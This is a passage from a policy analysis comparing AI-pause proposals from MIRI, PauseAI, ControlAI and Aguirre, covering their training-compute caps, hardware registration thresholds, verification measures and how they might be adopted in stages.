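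The plans disagree most about the run the size of DeepSeek-R1. MIRI forbids it because it uses four times the permitted compute. PauseAI forbids it because DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which already exceeded the exam limit. ControlAI's and Aguirre's compute figures would not cover it, but Aguirre's tiers would. Keep the Future Human lists OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, as strong in intelligence. R1 is the same kind of model and would probably count as strong in both generality and intelligence, which requires registration. A 2026 coding agent trained with the same compute would also be strong in autonomy, so its developer would need approval before training.

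For the driving model, Scher and colleagues would let the technical body presume approval, or even allow a run above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objected. Aguirre counts self-driving cars as strong only in autonomy, so the plan puts no duty on training them. PauseAI exempts narrow systems from its cap, but it is unclear whether its approval rule exempts them too. ControlAI has no exemption for narrow systems, though few of them come near 10^25 FLOP.

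A biology model could be more dangerous than a driving model and much smaller. AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and no plan has a compute threshold that a virology model of that size would cross. President Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models, but at 10^23 operations it was still about 500 times AlphaFold's total. In *Chapter 8* of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. PauseAI's check before deployment and ControlAI's demand for a safety case might also cover one. MIRI's draft would not restrict it, because its thresholds are meant to prevent superintelligence, not misuse of narrow tools.

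All four plans would let the large service continue in some form. MIRI's inspectors would watch the 32,000 chips to confirm that nobody trains on them. Aguirre's rule applies only if the owner connects a thousand or more H100s with fast links, which a service like this doesn't need. Under ControlAI's plan, the data centre would need a licence. The regulator could also stop the model from accessing outside systems or networks, even with authorisation, if it judged the scope of that access unsafe. That could matter a lot to a company whose product books flights or edits files.

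### Why the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's 10^24, partly because the two caps target different dangers. MIRI's plan, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because such an AI could lead quickly to superintelligence. Aguirre aims his cap at superintelligence itself and leaves weaker systems mainly to liability and his tiers. He concedes, in partial agreement with MIRI, that only a much lower limit would stop a dangerous AGI.

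PauseAI wants to stop anything beyond the level of GPT-4. ControlAI uses the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to decide whom to supervise, which is close to how Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds. We therefore can't tell from the shared number whether the two groups agree on danger.

The plans also have different dates. Aguirre published his cap in March 2025, for governments to adopt at once. MIRI published its cap in November 2025, for an agreement that might start two years later. At a threefold yearly improvement in methods, the 32 months between March 2025 and November 2027 are worth

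3^(32 ÷ 12) ≈ 19-fold,

so Aguirre's cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by then to forbid the same models. That is still about 50 times MIRI's cap.

These figures were meant to be temporary. Scholefield and colleagues note that the 2023 treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil had states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and that Heim and Koessler would allow revisions every couple of months. People who revised their own proposals have mostly raised the figures. Miotti's cap apparently rose from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in a year. The Future of Life Institute asked for a halt at GPT-4's level in 2023, and two years later its co-founder proposed a threshold of 48 times GPT-4's compute. The largest models had grown in both cases, but neither change came with a new estimate of the compute level at which models become dangerous.

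Aguirre's cap is a thousand times MIRI's, but the gap nearly disappears for some models because the plans count different compute. The distilled student from the earlier example needed 10^23 FLOP for its own training, and its teacher took 5 × 10^25. Aguirre counts both, so the student uses 5 percent of his cap. MIRI counts only the student's own training, which uses 10 percent of MIRI's cap. The student's share of MIRI's cap is therefore only twice its share of Aguirre's, compared with a thousand times for a model trained from scratch on human writing.

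What remains after aims, dates and counting is disagreement about danger. The invented example from the discussion of MIRI's cap helps to show how much a difference in judgement can matter. It assumed that superintelligence needs between 5 × 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP with mid-2025 methods, with each power of ten equally likely. Turning the formula round gives the highest cap for a given accepted chance *p* that a run at the cap would be enough:

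cap = 10^(26.7 + 5.3 × p) ÷ improvement in methods

| Accepted chance | Cap if methods are 9 times better | Cap if methods are 3,600 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 25% | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Accepting a 25 percent chance instead of a 1 percent chance raises the cap about 19-fold. Changing the assumption about methods moves it 400-fold, so the expected speed of progress matters much more here than risk tolerance. However, the two plans cite similar speeds, 2.5-fold a year in Aguirre and threefold in Scher and colleagues. At those rates, even someone who accepted only a 1 percent chance could allow about 60 times MIRI's cap.

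MIRI's researchers therefore need another reason for their lower figure, and they offer two. They fear sudden inventions like the transformer, which an average rate hides, and an AI that can do AI research, which may need far less compute than superintelligence. Aguirre shares the second worry, but he thinks strict liability would make companies hold back until they can control what they build. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. The two plans disagree most about whether law can manage a dangerous system below the cap, and less about how many FLOP such a system needs.

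The tenfold gap between PauseAI and MIRI is misleading for a simpler reason. PauseAI's exam limit now probably forbids some models that MIRI would allow. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 percent in December 2024 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer could reach that score in October 2026 with

3 × 10^24 ÷ 3^1.8 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is less than half of MIRI's cap. So a general model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP could get approval under MIRI's plan, while PauseAI would forbid it unless someone guaranteed its safety. PauseAI is the more lenient of the two only for models that are large but score badly, or for narrow ones.

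### Do each plan's own figures fit together?

A rule about training runs is only as good as the rule about hardware behind it. The test is to compare the smallest run that a plan regulates with the largest run that somebody could carry out in a year on hardware just under the plan's threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as its 16-bit peak speed, so

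FLOP in a year = threshold in FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7.

| Plan | Smallest regulated run | Hardware threshold | Largest run in a year below it | Runs that only paper rules catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | none | no limit | all of them |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | none |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
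| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

ControlAI's two figures fit together better than those in any other plan. Its bans on dangerous capabilities fit much less well with its licensing threshold, because they apply to models of any size. The owner of an unlicensed data centre could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about a year, and the regulator would have no record of the chips or of who rented them. If methods keep improving, models of that size will be the ones the bans are meant to stop.

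Small clusters would need 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap, but they could get around his speed limit on running systems much more easily. Copies of a model that exchange only text don't need fast links, so a company could run 100 separate clusters of 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s each and have them cooperate over ordinary connections. Together they would run just under his limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, and a few more clusters would exceed it. None of the clusters would need a governor's permission. Owners might still have to report their total computation under his scheme, but the total wouldn't show whether the clusters worked together.

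MIRI's chip limit protects its cap, but runs across a 50-fold range of sizes formally need approval and nobody could detect them from the hardware. MIRI's researchers accept this as a small risk.

Their figures fit less well for the chips that governments do know about. The data centre at New Carlisle, which has the power of about 700,000 H100s, could break the cap in about an hour. The draft would let officials slow the chips down, but a speed limit could not solve this alone. To make the same site take a year, they would have to hold each H100 to

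10^24 ÷ (700,000 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s,

about 1/22,000 of its 16-bit speed. One conversation with Kimi K2 needs about 700 times that much, so the data centre would be useless for the permitted services too. Officials would do better to slow the links between chips, which training needs and most services don't.

The draft has separate rules for open withdrawal. A country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a large stock before leaving. Scher and colleagues give no number for this limit. They also describe stronger options that their draft omits, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. A country that ignored the notice period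 would have its data centres intact on the first day, so the hour at New Carlisle remains the weakest point in the plan.

PauseAI's plan gives no hardware figure to test. If it set its registration threshold at 10^20 FLOP/s, the cluster capacity that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, the owner of an unregistered cluster just below it could reach the 10^25 FLOP cap in 28 hours. With a threshold of 160 H100s, that would take two years, as calculated earlier. ControlAI's licence threshold is close to 160 H100s, so PauseAI could use ControlAI's figure without any loss of protection.

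### The plans as successive stages

Since the plans require different amounts of political will, governments might adopt the milder ones first. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path of this kind. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before putting the full agreement into force.

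The path has no figure for the notice stage. Aguirre's registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fit there, and European companies already report runs of that size.

The hardware thresholds are easy to combine. Aguirre's is about 1,000 H100s, ControlAI's about 100, and MIRI's 16. MIRI's schedule for registering clusters has nearly the same steps. By the rough pattern used earlier, these thresholds would cover 700, 7,000 and 44,000 sites, respectively. A government could start with Aguirre's threshold and lower it later without any disadvantage, and its inspectors would learn the work at the few hundred sites that matter most.

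The plans disagree, though, about what happens at a registered site. Aguirre would leave the chips where they are and let a remote governor license their use, and he thinks today's chips contain the hardware for a first version. MIRI's researchers think owners could probably bypass such controls on current chips, so they want inspectors on site and small clusters moved into large facilities. Both may be right about different opponents. A remote governor may be enough when a country is restraining its own companies, which have a lot to lose if caught, but it isn't enough between rival states. MIRI would let remote controls replace the consolidation once there are chips that can resist a determined government.

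The training caps are much harder to put in order, because MIRI would let people keep every model that exists when its agreement starts. Suppose that governments adopted Aguirre's cap now and MIRI's in October 2028. Companies could spend two years training models up to 10^27 FLOP, with better methods each year. At a threefold yearly gain, a run at the cap in late 2028 would be worth

10^27 × 3^3.25 ≈ 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP

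with the methods of July 2025, or about 70 times the compute of Grok 4. These models would then be among the "existing" ones that MIRI's researchers consider safe enough to keep, a judgement they made about the models of 2025. If such a model could do serious harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

An interim cap would still be better than none. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach about 9 × 10^28 FLOP by October 2028, about 90 times Aguirre's limit. A government that planned to move to MIRI's rules would do better to cap training compute at the level of the largest model it knows of, or lower, than to leave room for growth.

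It would also have to choose one rule for old models. Aguirre's tiers prohibit deploying any model above the cap, which can be lowered. Lowering it to 10^24 FLOP under that rule would force companies to withdraw nearly every leading model in use, and governments could not recall those with public weights. MIRI's rule for old models would have to replace his before the cap was lowered.

PauseAI's exam limit would not work as an early stage. It already forbids almost any good new general model, so adding a cap of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP would restrict little else. ControlAI's licences could come early, but they don't restrict research into better methods, and each year of progress under them would cut the cap that MIRI needs to about a third.

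The plans also conflict over who decides. PauseAI wants a treaty process that no single country can veto. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto each, because MIRI thinks neither would join without one. ControlAI relies on national regulators in its briefs, but *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through a single international institution. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan and based on outright prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses it anyway, though he expects it to take even more political will and coordination. So he sees the choice between the two plans partly as one between what would be safest and what governments might accept.

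His scheme could lead into *A Narrow Path*, since his international agency could later oversee the single institution. Moving from there to MIRI's agreement would be difficult, because the institution would have to stop after years of developing models above everyone else's cap, and its member governments would have paid for those models. MIRI's researchers list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending their restrictions, so the institution fits better after MIRI's halt than before it.

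PauseAI urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act at once. Aguirre also starts with the United States and allows about a year for the domestic rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is a strong objection to PauseAI's cap as a national measure, because American companies would have to stop far below their present scale. The objection is weaker against Aguirre's cap, which would let them keep training up to twice the size of Grok 4 while the United States and China negotiated.
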